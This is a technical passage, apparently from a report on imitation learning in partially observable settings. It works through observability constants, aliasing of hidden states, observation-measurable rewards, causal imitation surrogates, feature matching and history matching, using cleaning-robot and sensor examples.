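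In the example with the bins, the dynamics can remove the alias completely. Suppose someone locks the square bin, so its share is zero for both robots. Every vector in the null space changes all four shares by the same amount, up or down, so if the square bin's share cannot change, neither can the others. Any learner that matches the expert's parts must then have the expert's occupancy.

Now suppose all the bins are open, and every episode starts at the red bin. The robot can then go to any bin at each step. With γ = 0.99, the first step takes up 0.01 of the discounted time. At every later step, the expert picks red with probability 49/99 and blue with probability 50/99, while the learner picks blue with probability 1/99 and round and square with probability 49/99 each. Their occupancies are as follows.

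| | Red | Blue | Round | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Both robots still produce all four kinds of part equally often. The TV between their occupancies is 0.98, so the fixed start lowers the maximum only from 1 to 0.98. Neither policy uses observations, so a robot that cannot read the bin labels can follow either one.

Dynamics can also shrink the set without reducing it to a point. Suppose that dirt under the rug works its way out into view with probability ½ at each step, whatever the cleaning robot does. By the balance equation, d(V) is at least 0.99 × ½ × d(H). A learner that matches the expert's pictures has d(V) = 0.10, so its share of H is at most 0.10/0.495, or about 0.20. With the same camera, the furthest matching learner is now at most 0.15 from the expert, compared with 0.85 before, because hidden dirt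 now tends to reappear in the pictures.

Arguments of this kind require knowing what every possible policy could do. Golowich and colleagues prefer conditions on the sensor alone, because an engineer often cannot change a system's dynamics but can install more or better sensors. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, give the example of a baby whose carer cannot change how it gets hungry but can measure how much milk it drinks.

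### The observability constant

The observability constant κ is the largest number for which every pair of occupancies d and d′, with observation marginals m and m′, satisfies

TV(m, m′) ≥ κ · TV(d, d′)

Golowich and colleagues take this condition from a 2007 paper by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, who called it the value of observation. Dobson and colleagues describe it as a reverse data-processing condition. When κ is above zero, dividing by it gives the upper bound that the data-processing inequality could not supply:

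TV(d, d′) ≤ TV(m, m′)/κ

By the data-processing inequality, κ is at most 1. Splitting z into its positive and negative parts, as before, shows that κ is the smallest TV between the observation distributions of two mixtures that have no state in common. Comparing states in pairs checks only mixtures that contain one state each, so it gives an upper bound on κ but no useful lower bound. For the four bins, the smallest TV between two rows is ½, while κ is 0.

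The definition of κ covers all distributions over states, including those no policy can produce. If the square bin is locked, we can drop that state and calculate κ for the other three, which gives ½. The worst case is an even mix of the red and blue bins against the round bin alone. An observation TV of 0.05 then implies a state TV of at most 0.10, whereas it gives no bound when all four bins are open.

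Golowich and colleagues use a noisy sensor as their example. It reports the true state with probability ½ and otherwise reports a state picked uniformly at random. The random reports have the same distribution for both agents, so they cancel when one marginal is subtracted from the other:

m(o) − m′(o) = ½ · (d(o) − d′(o))

Every difference shrinks by half, so κ = ½. If the sensor instead reports the true state with probability 0.01, then κ = 0.01. An observation TV of 0.005, which looks like an excellent match, then corresponds to a state TV of 0.5.

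Combining the new bound with the return bound for rewards between 0 and Rmax gives

|J_E − J_L| ≤ Rmax/((1 − γ) · κ) · TV(m_E, m_L)

If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return gap can be at most 100. An observation TV of 0.005 lowers that limit to 1 when κ = ½, but only to 50 when κ = 0.01.

A small κ also increases the data an engineer needs, because the number of readings required for a given accuracy grows as 1/κ². Suppose there are two states and the engineer wants to know an agent's share of time in one of them to within 0.05. The share of each reading must then be accurate to within 0.025 if κ = ½, and to within 0.0005 if κ = 0.01. The standard error of a share estimated from n independent readings is at most 0.5/√n, so the engineer needs about 400 readings in the first case and about a million in the second.

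Reinforcement learning similarly needs more data when sensors are weak. Liu, Chung and colleagues consider a task that works like a combination lock, in which the agent must take the one correct action at every step to get a reward. Until the final step, the sensor shows the state with probability α and otherwise gives a dummy symbol, which makes κ equal to α. They prove that the number of attempts any algorithm needs grows at least in proportion to 1/α, until it reaches the number needed to try a constant fraction of all the combinations.

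These guarantees depend on measuring the differences in TV. For KL, there may be no positive constant even when κ is ½. If the expert never visits a state where the learner spends 0.001 of its time, the KL divergence from the learner's occupancy to the expert's is infinite. But the sensor that is right half the time gives every reading some probability in every state, so the KL divergence between the observation marginals is finite and very small. Belzig, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-type Data Processing Inequality*, prove a related negative result for quantum channels and also contrast it with the quantum counterpart of TV.

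### How many observations a sensor needs

If κ is above zero, the sensor must have at least as many possible observations as there are states. An alias is a nonzero solution z to a set of linear equations with zero on the right-hand side, with one unknown for each state and one equation for each observation. When there are more states than observations, such a solution always exists, so κ cannot be above zero.

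The improved camera from the previous section, which shows the lump under the rug in one picture out of five, has a different row for each of the three states but only two kinds of picture. An agent that is always in H produces the same distribution of pictures as an agent that spends 0.8 of its time in C and 0.2 in V. The expert's occupancy of (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) over (C, H, V) makes 0.11 of the pictures dirty-looking, and so does (0.45, 0.55, 0). A learner with the second occupancy never leaves dirt in view, hides it under the rug more than half the time, and is 0.50 from the expert in TV.

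Having enough observations does not guarantee that κ is above zero. The four bins produce four kinds of part, but the channel's rank is only 3.

Current theory still commonly requires at least as many observations as states, as *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) does. Other work avoids this requirement by using sequences of observations, which are far more numerous. With two symbols and 1,000 states, ten readings in a row give 1,024 possible sequences, already more than the number of states, and the count is higher if the agent can vary its actions. Liu, Chung and colleagues state a condition on sequences with a fixed number of steps, and *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) adapts it to environments with several agents. Because both conditions concern sequences, they give no guarantee to a learner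 that matches only single observations.

### Estimating the constant

For a known channel with few states, one can calculate κ directly. For each way of dividing the states into two groups, one finds the mixture of the first group and the mixture of the second whose observation distributions are closest in TV. This is a linear programme, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. κ is the smallest distance found over all the divisions. Four states require 7 such calculations, but 30 states require more than 500 million.

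There is probably no fast way to compute κ for every channel. Dobson and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by turning any network into a sensor whose hidden state is a node. Each reading consists of a random link and one of its two ends. If the hidden state is one of those ends, the reading gives that end; otherwise a coin toss picks the end. Two mixtures are hard to distinguish if they cover two groups of nodes with few links between them. Finding κ therefore amounts to finding the split with the fewest links between the groups relative to their sizes, which was already known to be NP-hard.

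The smallest singular value α of the channel is easier to calculate. It is the smallest factor by which the channel multiplies the ordinary Euclidean length of a vector, and Liu, Chung and colleagues call a POMDP weakly revealing if α is above zero. For N states and M possible observations they prove that

α/√N ≤ κ ≤ 4·√M·α

The lower bound follows from comparing two ways of measuring a vector. The sum of the absolute values of its entries is at least its length and, for a vector with N entries, at most √N times its length. Let y be the difference between two observation marginals, and z the difference between the occupancies behind them. Then

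Σₒ |y(o)| ≥ ‖y‖ ≥ α · ‖z‖ ≥ (α/√N) · Σₛ |z(s)|

Half of each sum is a total variation distance, so κ is at least α/√N. The two bounds imply that α and κ are either both zero or both positive, but their sizes can be very different in a large environment.

In an example by Dobson and colleagues, two agents can have no states in common and still produce nearly the same observations. The example has two groups of n states. Half the readings identify a pair of states, one from each group, that includes the current state, so they do not indicate the group. The other half weakly indicate the group, with a bias that shrinks as 1/√n. The Euclidean constant, which Dobson and colleagues calculate only for vectors whose entries add up to zero, is at least 0.069 for every n. But if each agent spreads its time evenly over a different group, the TV between their observations is only 1/(4√n), or 0.0025 with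 10,000 states in each group. An engineer who saw only the value 0.069 could easily trust the sensor too much.

Dobson and colleagues propose a weaker property, decodability, that is easy to check. A channel is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ in every state. A single linear programme finds the largest such ρ, which is always at least κ²/9. If ρ is above zero, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal plan in a known POMDP in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

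Decodability does not guarantee that an imitator who matches the observations also matches the states. For the original cleaning camera, one can guess V when the picture looks dirty and toss a coin between C and H when it looks clean. This rule is right at least half the time in every state, so ρ = ½, yet κ = 0. The planner in this theory can work with its uncertainty about the state because it knows the dynamics and the rewards, and the rewards depend only on the observations. An imitator, however, needs matching pictures to imply matching states. For an imitator, ρ is useful mainly as a warning, because κ is at most 3√ρ. If ρ = 0.0001, for example, κ is at most 0.03.

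### Are camera images rich enough?

Someone who works with camera images may object that none of this applies to them, because a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10^9,864 possible values. If each image can come from only one state, the images identify the states and κ = 1.

Theorists call problems of this kind block MDPs. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning with Tractable Planning in Low-Rank POMDP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines them as problems in which the current observation determines the state uniquely. *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) classes them as technically not partially observable. The singular value is a poor measure for block MDPs. Liu, Chung and colleagues guarantee only that α ≥ 1/√M, which is 0.001 for a million possible images, even though κ is 1. *Optimistic MLE* avoids this problem by extending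 the observability condition to continuous observations, with learning guarantees that do not depend on the number of possible images.

The objection is correct for a robot whose camera shows everything that matters, but it fails when part of what matters doesn't affect the image. We can write the state as a pair (v, u), where v is everything that affects the image and u is everything else, such as the contents of a closed drawer or the floor under a rug. Two states with the same v and different u have identical rows, so κ = 0 however many possible images there are. A sharper camera may show every fibre of the rug and every change in the daylight, and still produce the same distribution of images with or without dirt underneath. Higher resolution helps only if something hidden affects the image slightly, as dirt does when it makes a lump in the rug.

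An engineer also cannot reliably tell from the images that the model is missing a state. Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues point out that several different POMDPs can describe the same observable process. Suppose dirt under the rug never comes out and no robot can lift the rug. A model with two states, "looks clean" and "looks dirty", then predicts every sequence of images as well as the model with C, H and V, but κ is 1 in the smaller model and 0 in the larger one. Someone who knows that dirt under the rug matters has to supply the list of states.

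Adding a second sensor can remove the ambiguity. The camera cannot distinguish C from H, and a pressure mat that responds only to dirt under the rug cannot distinguish C from V, but together they identify all three states. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) uses the same idea for teams and opponents: the agents' joint observations must be informative about the state, but each agent's own observations need not be.

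With several sensors, the learner must match the readings jointly. Suppose a building has two doors, each with its own sensor. The expert keeps both doors open half the time and both closed the other half. The learner always keeps exactly one door open, each for half the time. Each sensor reports "open" half the time for both agents, so a separate discriminator for each sensor finds no difference. A discriminator that receives both readings at once can distinguish the agents every time.

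## Which rewards keep the return gap bounded

When the observability constant κ is zero, matching observations gives no general bound on how far apart the hidden states are. But designers mostly care about the return, and some differences between hidden states don't affect it. For instance, dirt under the rug doesn't lower the return if the owner only wants the floor to look tidy.

### Rewards that depend only on the observation

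A reward is measurable if the observation alone determines it. Formally, there is a function g such that r(s) = g(o) for every state s and every observation o that s can produce. Two states that can produce the same observation must therefore have the same reward.

For a measurable reward, the observation marginal is enough to calculate the return. Each row of the channel sums to 1, so

Σₛ d(s) · r(s) = Σₛ d(s) · Σₒ O(o | s) · g(o) = Σₒ m(o) · g(o)

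Let ‖g‖ be the largest absolute value of g. The derivation of the earlier return bound, with observations in place of states, then gives

|J_E − J_L| ≤ 2‖g‖/(1 − γ) · TV(m_E, m_L)

The bound does not include the TV between the state occupancies, so it holds even if the two agents visit no states in common. As with the earlier bound, only the spread of the scores matters, so if they lie in an interval of width w, we can replace 2‖g‖ with w.

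The two cleaning robots, whose pictures have identical distributions, show the difference between a reward for looking clean and a reward for being clean:

| Reward | C | H | V | Expert's return | Learner's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the picture looks clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 if the room is clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 85 | 10 |

The first reward is measurable, with a score of 1 for "looks clean" and 0 for "looks dirty". Under this reward, a learner whose distribution of pictures is within 0.05 of the expert's in total variation loses at most 5 points of return. The second reward is 1 in state C and 0 in state H. Both states look clean, so no g can give the correct reward in both.

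Sun and colleagues use a cost that depends only on the observation, and they note that an expected cost close to the expert's does not imply a similar distribution over states.

### The exact condition for noisy sensors

With a noisy sensor, one state can produce several readings, and it would be too strict to require the same score for all of them. The calculation above used only the average score in each state. It is therefore enough that

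r(s) = Σₒ O(o | s) · g(o) for every state s

or, in shorter notation, r(s) = E[g(o) | s]. In linear algebra, this means that r lies in the range of the channel, the set of all reward tables that one can build as weighted sums of the channel's columns. The bound with ‖g‖ then holds exactly as before.

For the robot that picks parts from four bins, a reward of 1 for every red part averages 1 at the red bin, 0 at the blue bin and ½ at the round and square bins. This reward satisfies the range condition, with a score of 1 for red parts and 0 for blue ones. If the robot instead earns 1 for being at the red bin, the expert that divides its time between red and blue has a return of 50 at γ = 0.99. The learner that divides its time between round and square produces the same parts but has a return of 0.

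A reward satisfies the range condition exactly when its dot product with every vector in the channel's null space is zero. For the four bins, the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1, −1), so the red and blue rewards must add up to the same total as the round and square rewards. The reward for red parts meets this requirement, since 1 + 0 = ½ + ½, but the reward for being at the red bin does not, since 1 + 0 ≠ 0 + 0.

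The same test shows that the condition is necessary if every distribution over states is the occupancy of some policy. Suppose r fails it. Then there is a vector z for which

Σₛ O(o | s) · z(s) = 0 for every o, but Σₛ z(s) · r(s) ≠ 0

As before, we split z into its positive and negative parts and rescale them to get two occupancies with identical observation marginals. If t is the sum of the positive entries, the two returns differ by |Σₛ z(s) · r(s)| / (t · (1 − γ)). Since TV(m_E, m_L) is zero, no multiple of it can bound this difference.

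The dynamics limit which occupancies are possible, but these limits rarely make a reward safe if it fails the test. For example, if the starting bin is fixed but the robot can then move freely, it still controls 0.99 of its discounted time, so the gap shrinks by only 1 per cent. A reward outside the range becomes safe only if the dynamics rule out every harmful shift of time between states. Locking the square bin does this, and every reward is then safe.

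The number of linearly independent rewards that satisfy the condition equals the channel's rank. For the original cleaning camera, the rank is 2, and the safe rewards are those that treat C and H alike. The camera that shows the lump under the rug in one picture out of five also has rank 2, but its safe rewards are those with

r(H) = 0.8 · r(C) + 0.2 · r(V)

A reward for being clean still fails this condition. A reward of 1 in C and H and 0 in V was safe with the original camera but no longer is. An agent that is always in H earns 1 per step, while its alias from earlier, which spends 0.8 of its time in C and 0.2 in V, earns 0.8. The new camera separates C from H a little, but it also confuses H with V.

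### When the scores are too large to help

A reward can satisfy the condition exactly and still have a useless bound. Take the sensor that distinguishes two states correctly 51 per cent of the time, and let the reward be 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The scores must satisfy

0.51 · g₁ + 0.49 · g₂ = 1

0.49 · g₁ + 0.51 · g₂ = 0

The solution is g₁ = 25.5 and g₂ = −24.5. The sensor is so weak that the scores must be far apart for their averages to differ by 1. The scores differ by 50, so at γ = 0.99 the return gap is at most 5,000 times the TV between the observation marginals. This bound is 50 at a TV of 0.01 and 100 at a TV of 0.02, and 100 is already the largest gap possible with this reward.

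Large scores also make the return hard to estimate. If an agent divides its time evenly between the two states, the score of a single reading has a standard deviation of 25. The average over 10,000 independent readings then has a standard error of 0.25, a quarter of the reward's range.

The size of g also depends on the reward. Suppose a camera always shows whether the floor is clean but is only 51 per cent reliable about whether the window is locked. For a clean-floor reward, g can use scores of 0 and 1, but for a locked-window reward the scores must span 50. A designer who knows which reward matters can calculate g for it, whereas κ has to cover the worst reward and is only 0.02 for this camera. If several functions g satisfy the condition, a linear programme finds the one with the narrowest interval.

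### Rewards that almost satisfy the condition

Many rewards depend mostly on what the sensor shows and slightly on what it misses. To cover them, choose any scores g and write Og for the table of average scores, one entry per state. The reward is then Og plus an error r − Og. Splitting the return gap in the same way gives

(1 − γ) · (J_E − J_L) = Σₒ (m_E(o) − m_L(o)) · g(o) + Σₛ (d_E(s) − d_L(s)) · (r − Og)(s)

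Bounding the two sums separately leads to

(1 − γ) · |J_E − J_L| ≤ 2‖g‖ · TV(m_E, m_L) + 2‖r − Og‖ · TV(d_E, d_L)

This holds for every g. Setting g to zero recovers the bound for states, and a g that satisfies the range condition removes the second term.

For the cleaning robots and the reward for being clean, we can give "looks clean" a score of ½ and "looks dirty" a score of 0. The average scores in C, H and V are then ½, ½ and 0, so the errors are ½, −½ and 0. The first term of the bound is zero because the pictures match. The second is 2 × ½ × 0.75 = 0.75, which equals the true value of (1 − γ) times the gap, 0.01 × 75 = 0.75. The bound is exact here, but it is no tighter than the bound for rewards between 0 and 1 that uses only the state occupancies, because the reward depends on exactly what the camera misses.

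The bound is much tighter when the owner minds hidden dirt only a little. Let the reward be 1 in C, 0.9 in H and 0 in V. With a score of 0.95 for "looks clean", the largest error is 0.05, so the return gap is at most 100 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.75 = 7.5. The actual returns, 89.5 and 82, differ by exactly that much, whereas the bound from the states alone would be 75. Even if the owner doesn't know the TV between the state distributions, it is at most 1, so any learner that matches the pictures loses at most 10 points of return.

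With the lump-sensitive camera, the best scores for the reward for being clean are 0.6 for "looks clean" and −0.4 for "looks dirty". These scores are off by 0.4 in all three states, compared with ½ for the original camera. Twice this error is 0.8, which is also the difference in average reward between the agent that is always in H and its alias that spends 0.8 of its time in C. The two match because, by linear-programming duality, twice the smallest possible error equals the largest difference in average reward between two agents with identical observation marginals, as long as every occupancy is reachable. An engineer who knows the channel and the reward can therefore calculate the worst case before collecting any demonstrations.

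### Imitation surrogates

Matching can also protect the return when the matched variables carry all of the policy's influence on the reward. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, call such a set of variables an imitation surrogate. They define it with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Let X be the action, Y the hidden reward and S a set of observed variables. They add arrows into X from each of the policy's inputs and from a new node X̂, which represents the choice of policy. S is an imitation surrogate if Y is independent of X̂ given S in the enlarged diagram.

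In other words, once we know S, knowing which policy chose the action does not help us predict the reward. It follows that

P(y | policy) = Σₛ P(y | S = s) · P(S = s | policy)

where s runs over the values of S. The first factor is the same for every policy. A learner that matches the expert's distribution of S therefore matches the whole distribution of the reward, including its average.

In Zhang and colleagues' simplest diagram, the action X affects W, W affects S, and S affects the reward Y. A hidden common cause also affects the expert's action and S. Cloning can fail here because the expert may choose its action based on the hidden cause, while a clone only reproduces how often the expert takes each action. Matching S still works because the action and the hidden cause can affect Y only through S.

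If the learner can act in the environment, it can measure S directly. Zhang and colleagues consider the harder case in which the learner has only recordings and must predict how an untried policy would change S. In this diagram, the recordings of W make that prediction possible. Suppose S would equal 1 in 60 per cent of cases if the learner always took action 1, and in 20 per cent if it always took action 0. If S = 1 in half of the expert's recordings, the learner can match the expert by taking action 1 with probability 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. If S = 1 in 70 per cent of the recordings, no mixture of the two actions matches the expert, because the expert benefits from information that the learner does not have.

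Zhang and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. X, S and Y each had two values, and W was an image of a 0 or a 1 that depended on the action. They trained a generative model to reproduce the recorded combinations of X, W and S, then trained a policy inside this model until its S matched the expert's. The resulting reward distribution had an L1 distance (summed absolute difference) of 0.063 from the expert's, compared with 0.190 for cloning. Since Y has only two values, the probability of each was off by about 3 percentage points with the surrogate and 9.5 with cloning. The problem was synthetic, with a single decision and a known diagram, so the result supports the method but doesn't show how often real tasks have a surrogate.

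Surrogates can be compared with the range condition using h(o), the average reward given an observation. If h is the same for every policy, the return is Σₒ m(o) · h(o) / (1 − γ), and h can replace g in the bound. Averaging g over the observations that a state produces must give that state's reward, whereas h averages the reward over the states that can produce an observation. An advantage of h is that it never exceeds the largest reward, so huge scores are not a problem.

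The sensor that is right 51 per cent of the time satisfies the range condition but is not a surrogate, because the average reward given a reading depends on the policy. Whatever the reading, an agent that is always in the good state earns 1 and an agent that is always in the bad state earns 0.

When the policy has limited control, the return gap can be bounded even though the reward fails the range condition. Suppose that no cleaning robot can touch the rug, and that dirt blows under it in one out of every 18 rooms that look clean. The reward for being clean still fails the range condition, but its average given "looks clean" is 17/18 for every robot, so a robot that matches the expert's pictures also matches its return. The lazier learner from earlier, with shares of 0.68, 0.04 and 0.28 in C, H and V, fits this case. Its pictures are 0.18 from the expert's in TV, so the bound on the return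 gap is 100 × 17/18 × 0.18 = 17, which equals the true gap of 85 − 68 = 17.

This protection disappears once a robot learns to lift the rug. If every occupancy is reachable, an agent can remain in any single state, and the average reward given an observation is then that state's reward. So h is the same for every policy only if all states that can produce the same observation have the same reward, which is the strict definition of measurability.

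*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, the 2023 follow-up, gives a business example in which the action is a company's price, the surrogate is its sales and the hidden reward is its profit.

Any pricing policy that produces the same distribution of sales as the expert's also produces the same distribution of profit. The example depends on the diagram having no direct arrow from price to profit. If "sales" means units sold, sales are no longer a surrogate, because a lower price reduces the profit on each unit.

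*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* also covers a more general model that has a surrogate in only one of two economic conditions. In the other condition, copying the expert's action frequencies is enough. In a synthetic test, a policy that combined the two methods had an average reward of 1.358, compared with 1.367 for the expert and about 1.19 for two simpler forms of copying.

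A variable can be a good indicator of the state without being an imitation surrogate. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a simulated ant robot with a compass that responds to both its orientation and a hidden wind. The compass readings have no effect on where the ant goes, so a learner could match them and still miss the goal. Tagor and colleagues deal with hidden causes by selecting the inputs that the policy can safely use, rather than by matching a surrogate.

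### Feature matching and moment matching

The idea of restricting the reward is older than adversarial imitation. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by k features φ₁(s), …, φ_k(s), such as whether a car has just crashed or is in the middle lane. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights w whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Let μ be the list of expected discounted feature totals for a policy. Its return is then w · μ, so

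|J_E − J_L| = |w · (μ_E − μ_L)| ≤ ‖μ_E − μ_L‖

where the last expression is the ordinary Euclidean distance. If the feature totals are within ε of the expert's, the return is too, whatever the weights are.

Matching observation marginals is a special case of feature matching, with one feature per observation o whose value in state s is O(o | s). Each feature's expected discounted total is m(o)/(1 − γ). A reward satisfies the range condition exactly when it is a weighted sum of these features, with the scores g as the weights. Abbeel and Ng also considered rewards that are not quite linear in the features. They state that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the linear fit, which corresponds to the second term in the approximate bound.

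Their algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. A mixture of the policies it has found comes close to the expert's feature totals, even if the algorithm never recovers the true weights. The number of demonstrations needed to guarantee success depends on the number of features, the discount factor and the desired accuracy, but not on the number of states.

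One of Abbeel and Ng's test environments contains harmless aliasing. It is a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 regions of 256 cells each, and the features record only the region. Two agents can match on every feature while visiting different cells within each region, but this does not affect the return because all the cells in a region have the same reward.

In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) extend the idea from weighted sums to general classes of functions. A moment is the expected value of a function along an agent's trajectory. If the class contains the true reward and the learner matches the expert's moment for every function in the class, their returns are equal. If the learner's and expert's per-step averages differ by at most ε for every function, the loss over T steps is at most proportional to εT. Swamy and colleagues show that this rate is the best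 possible, using the example of an agent that falls off a cliff with probability ε at the start and stays at the bottom.

Sun and colleagues compare observations using an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference in expected value over a class of functions. If the class contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the metric is twice the TV as defined here. A smaller class makes matching easier, because the learner can ignore differences that no plausible reward depends on, but the guarantee then covers fewer rewards.

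No choice of discriminator class avoids aliasing. A discriminator that receives only pictures can compare only functions of pictures, and the reward for being clean is not a function of pictures. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) makes the same point about moments that depend on a hidden context, which the learner cannot evaluate, so it cannot solve the matching problem directly.

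### How much must the designer know about the reward?

An obvious objection to all these conditions is that someone who knows that the reward is measurable seems to know the reward, and could write it down and use ordinary reinforcement learning instead of imitation. If the range condition holds and g is known, g(o) can indeed serve as the reward signal, because its average in every state equals the true reward.

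A person can know which variables a reward depends on without knowing its formula. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. They could list relevant factors such as speed, distance to other cars and collisions, but not how to weigh them against each other. A homeowner may know that only the room's appearance matters to visitors without being able to say how much worse a stain is than a pile of books. The bound for measurable rewards requires only that some g exists and that its scores are not too large.

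In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) make this kind of knowledge precise for single-decision tasks, such as answering a question. They assume that the true reward belongs to a known class and make no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses among good answers. They show that, for an optimal demonstrator, this assumption is weaker than the usual one that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class.

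In the simplest version, every answer is right or wrong, the demonstrator is always right, and the learner is never told whether its own answers were right. The learner gives each candidate reward a weight. For each possible answer, it adds up the weights of the candidates that count that answer as right, and it chooses the answer with the highest sum. After each demonstration, it discards the candidates that count the demonstrated answer as wrong and doubles the weight of any remaining candidate that counts the learner's own answer as wrong. Joshi and colleagues prove that the total weight never rises. Each mistake doubles the true reward's weight, which cannot exceed the total, so the number of mistakes is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

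The learner in this scheme does not have to match the demonstrator's distribution of answers. In an extreme case from the same paper, the only candidate reward counts every answer as correct, so any answer earns full reward. But with infinitely many possible questions, no amount of data is enough to copy the demonstrator's preferences among the answers.

Two other recent papers also replace assumptions about the expert with assumptions about rewards or values. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows experts that the learner's policy class cannot represent, and its goal is a policy that does well under every reward in a known class. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) relies on the structure of value functions, which give the expected total future reward after an action.

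Knowing the class of rewards is not always enough to learn efficiently. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove this for tasks with just two decisions and unknown dynamics. Even if the learner knows the exact reward, can act in the environment and can ask the expert what to do, the number of rounds it needs can grow in proportion to the number of states. The learner knows which states are good but not which actions lead to them. This also weakens the original objection, because a designer who has written down the reward may still need an expert to show how to obtain it.

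Viano and colleagues get better results by assuming that the expert's value function belongs to a known class and by letting the learner query the expert in situations the learner itself reaches. In a synthetic environment, their method quickly closed the return gap while the total variation distance between its trajectories and the expert's stayed constant. This shows that closing the gap doesn't always require matching the expert's trajectories, but the states were fully visible, so the experiment didn't test hidden states.

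When a learner sees only pictures, the choice of candidate rewards is crucial, and the demonstrations cannot settle it, because an expert that wants the room to be clean may produce the same pictures as one that wants it to look clean. The designer can estimate the expert's average reward under any candidate that depends only on the picture. Under a reward for the room being clean, however, that average could be anything from 0 to 0.90, because the separate pictures determine only the total time spent in C and H.

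## What changes when whole histories are matched

Separate pictures don't determine how a robot divides its time between C and H. They omit the order in which they appeared and the actions the robot took in between, both of which could help. Comparing whole histories includes this information. If both agents act only on their histories, the comparison limits how much their hidden states can differ, even when no sensor ever reveals the state.

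### What single pictures leave out

Suppose every episode starts with visible dirt, and the cleaning robot can vacuum or sweep. At each step, either action makes the dirt disappear from view with probability 1/11. If the robot was vacuuming, the room is then clean with probability 17/18 and has dirt under the rug with probability 1/18. If it was sweeping, these probabilities are 1/9 and 8/9. After that, nothing the robot does changes the room.

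Suppose the expert always vacuums and the learner always sweeps. With γ = 0.99, each robot spends 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 10/11) = 0.10 of its discounted time in V. The expert spends 0.85 in C and 0.05 in H, while the learner spends 0.10 in C and 0.80 in H. These are the occupancies of the two robots with the same pictures from the start of the report. Both robots finish with a picture of a tidy floor, and even their full sequences of pictures have the same distribution. Only the action records distinguish them, because the expert's contains only vacuuming and the learner's contains only sweeping.

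For these two robots, pairing each picture with the action that follows it would be enough, but other tasks need more. Suppose a robot first opens the left or right of two bins, then tips its dustpan over the left or right one. Dirt tipped over a closed bin slides under the rug, and the camera shows neither the open bin nor the hidden dirt. The expert picks a side by coin toss and uses it both times. The learner also picks the first side this way, but then tips over the other one. At each step, both robots choose each side half the time, so their picture-action pairs have identical distributions. Yet the expert's dirt always lands in a bin, and the learner's never does. Telling the robots apart requires looking at both actions of an episode together.

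A history does this by listing everything the agent has observed and done so far:

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

### Why beliefs do not depend on the policy

The belief b(s | h) is the probability that the environment is in state s, given the history h. Two agents share an environment if they have the same starting distribution μ, transition probabilities P and observation channel O. They then have the same belief after the same history, however different their policies are, as long as each policy π chooses actions using only the history and perhaps its own coin tosses.

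To prove this, write down the probability of one particular sequence of states together with a history:

μ(s₀) · O(o₀ | s₀) · Πₖ π(aₖ | hₖ) · P(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ) · O(oₖ₊₁ | sₖ₊₁)

where k runs from 0 to t − 1. Summing over all the earlier states gives the joint probability of the current state and the history. The factors π(aₖ | hₖ) contain no states, so they come out of the sum:

Pr(sₜ = s, hₜ = h) = [Πₖ π(aₖ | hₖ)] · W(s, h)

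W depends only on the environment. To get the belief, divide by the total probability of the history, which contains the same product of policy factors. The product cancels:

b(s | h) = W(s, h) / Σₛ′ W(s′, h)

For example, if the robot gets a dirty-looking picture, vacuums for one step and then gets a clean-looking picture, the probability of dirt under the rug is 1/18. This probability is the same whether the robot always vacuums or does so once a year.

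One can also compute the belief step by step. Golowich and colleagues use the standard update, in which the new belief in s′ after action a and observation o is proportional to

O(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Again, no term contains the policy. *On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proves a version of this result for a controller designed on a model that differs from the real system. The proof above fails if the expert can see the hidden state, because the expert's policy factors then depend on the hidden states and can't be moved outside the sum.

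### From histories to states

Let η(h) be the discounted share of time at which an agent's history so far is h. Averaging the beliefs with these shares gives the state occupancy:

d(s) = Σₕ b(s | h) · η(h)

This has the same form as the formula that turned states into observations. The table of beliefs has one row per history and acts as a channel from histories to states, and both agents share it. The data-processing inequality therefore gives

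D_f(d_L, d_E) ≤ D_f(η_L, η_E)

Now the quantity that an engineer can observe is the upper bound, and the hidden one is below it. For rewards between 0 and Rmax, the return bound becomes

|J_E − J_L| ≤ Rmax/(1 − γ) · TV(η_E, η_L)

If the two agents have the same distribution of histories, they have the same state occupancy and the same return. The engineer does not need to know the table of beliefs, and κ can be zero. Even a camera that always returns a black image is enough in principle. The history is then the action record, and two agents with the same distribution of action sequences affect the same environment in the same way.

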